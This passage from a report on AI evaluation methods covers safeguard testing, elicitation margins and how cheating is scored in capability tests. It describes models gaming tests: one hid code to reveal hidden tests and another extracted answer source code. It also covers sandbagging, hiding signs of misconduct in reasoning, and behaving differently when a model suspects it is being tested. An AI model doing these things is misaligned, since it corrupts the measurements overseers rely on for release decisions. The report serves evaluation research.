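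| Found | Weak | Not safe to deploy in any form until the safeguards improve |

A "not found" result again depends on elicitation, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge. Companies often train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, so a version without safeguards may not exist until the developer builds one. Attempts to remove refusals can also fail. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests of Llama models as "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues point out that the models still refused some requests. A low score from such a model could mean either that it was unable to do the task or that it refused.

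FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* applies the approach to four older models. Instead of testing them without safeguards, the researchers used multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while the other three models each complied with fewer than 15%.

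With limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, only GPT-4o exceeds both. FAR.AI calls these limits arbitrary, and they do affect the result. Lowering the knowledge limit to 50% would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same group as o1. Answering a chemistry question also takes far less ability than helping someone make a weapon. The example still shows why one test isn't enough, because o1 looks similar to GPT-4o on knowledge and to Gemini on refusal.

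For published weights, the release decision should rest on the test without safeguards (section 3). For a model on the developer's own servers, both tests matter, but the test with safeguards gives only a lower bound on the harm, because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

### How the scoring of cheating changed METR's result

Even with the model and its set-up fixed, the tester has to decide what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same type of agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

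METR measures a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
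| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with an estimated horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's standard method and failed under the other two. With a limit of 100 hours, it would have failed only if cheating counted as success. The result would still depend on how METR treated cheating if the developer used the upper end of the confidence interval instead. At a limit of 100 hours, the model would then pass if cheating counted as failure and fail if METR left out the runs with cheating.

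Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated can understate its ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success overstates its ability at ordinary work, where there is usually no hidden answer to find. Leaving such runs out would be unbiased only if the model cheated at random, but models may well cheat more on tasks they find hard. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

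The right rule depends on what the gate is for. If it tests hacking ability, breaking out of the test environment may itself be evidence of that skill. If it tests behaviour, the same run is a failure, however well the model completed the task. If it tests software or research ability, testers would do best to remove the exploit and rerun the task. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so changing the elicitation might reduce the problem before scoring.

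METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

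### When a model underperforms on purpose

A model can raise its score by cheating or lower it by sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Repeating the test does little to correct for sandbagging, because the model may underperform every time. A thousand failures would then look like strong evidence that it lacks the ability.

Further training is a more promising remedy. If testers reward the model for succeeding at the dangerous task, or at harmless tasks that need the same skills, it has less opportunity to keep failing on purpose. This is one reason to include further training in a capability test even when users can't train the released model. Further training is expensive, though, and a capable model could in principle resist it.

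Testers can also read the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure, but Astra could hide such signs when testers pushed it to (section 2). METR drew some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. In METR's view, OpenAI's success in catching cheating and concealment suggests that the company would also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. This reassurance is modest, because catching clumsy misconduct is weak evidence that OpenAI would catch skilful misconduct. METR also recognises this problem, and might become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

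### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort test results even when the model's abilities stay the same. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the queries it takes to be real and never on those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test queries and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, its failure rate will be 0.01% in the test and 0.95% in use. A larger sample would make the 0.01% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

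Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from ordinary use or an evaluation. They also had monitors check the reasoning of the model that produced the transcript. The monitors looked for statements that someone was testing the model's alignment and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model is being overseen.

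| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

OpenAI reports that the detector's figure was 5.1% for simulated deployments, which are built from real conversations (section 4). The other two measures were also close to those for real use, and no rate differed by more than a factor of 2.6.

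The detector's figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked directly, but not that it noticed during the test or that noticing changed what it did. The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. On ordinary capability tests, it recognised nearly every transcript as a test, yet the monitor found no case of the model reasoning that someone was testing its alignment.

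A monitor judged that awareness of being tested influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments, which is some evidence that awareness affects behaviour. But a model's written reasoning may not reveal the real cause of a decision, so a better check is to change how realistic the test looks and see whether the behaviour changes. When AISI did this with Mythos 5 (section 7), the model still attacked when it had evidence that the target was real, so a belief that the situation was fake can't fully explain the attacks.

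Recognising a test can raise or lower a model's measured failure rate. In AISI's simulations (section 7), suspecting a test may have made Opus 5.5 behave better and Astra attack more readily. A developer therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that the real failure rate is higher than the measured one.

Simulated deployment avoids most of the obvious clues, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had taken part in. Before a release, the new model would continue its predecessor's conversations instead, and it might notice the difference in style. Section 4 described a possible sign of this in OpenAI's coding simulation of Astra. Tests for rare, severe misconduct are even harder to disguise, because ordinary conversations contain few suitable situations and testers have to invent them.

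### Margins for elicitation nobody has tried

The safety buffers in section 2 allow for models that improve between tests. Developers also need a margin for better elicitation of the same model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds when designing the evaluation, before the results can influence the choice. The margin should be part of that agreement. The EU code calls for a "sufficiently wide" margin when a developer compares a model with one it already considers safe, but doesn't specify how wide.

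When the main uncertainty is the attacker's budget, testers can base the margin on the measured curve. In AISI's example of a rise from 5% to 30%, a steady gain would add about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens. If attackers are likely to have eight times the tested budget during the model's lifetime, the margin would be three doublings, or about 16 points, which would lower a 20% limit to about 4% in the test. If they are likely to have 25 times the tested budget, the margin would be 25 points. That is more than the 20% limit, so no score could pass and the developer would have to test at a larger budget.

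The calculation relies on the curve keeping its shape. Newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a slope measured on last year's model may give too small a margin. AISI is working on ways to forecast results at high token budgets from runs with smaller budgets. It also wants to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a larger one still lets the model solve harder tasks. But a curve that has levelled off shows only that more tokens don't help with the software and tools used in the test. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different method might still produce large gains.

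Past gains are the best available guide to how much new elicitation methods will help. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Anthropic's original sixfold buffer (section 2) looks small by comparison. If a model were just below the warning level, a technique equivalent to a fivefold increase would bring it to 83% of the threshold, and one equivalent to a twentyfold increase would take it to more than three times the threshold.

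That comparison is somewhat unfair to a developer whose tests already include the best known techniques, because the margin then has to cover only techniques not yet discovered. Past gains are weak evidence of how much those techniques will add, and AISI's range can't be converted directly into points on a particular test, so no general figure for the margin has strong support.

Regular retesting reduces how much progress a margin has to cover. METR's template calls for a new round of testing at least every six months, and whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Retesting helps less once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't withdraw them. The original margin then has to cover every technique anyone finds for as long as people use the model.
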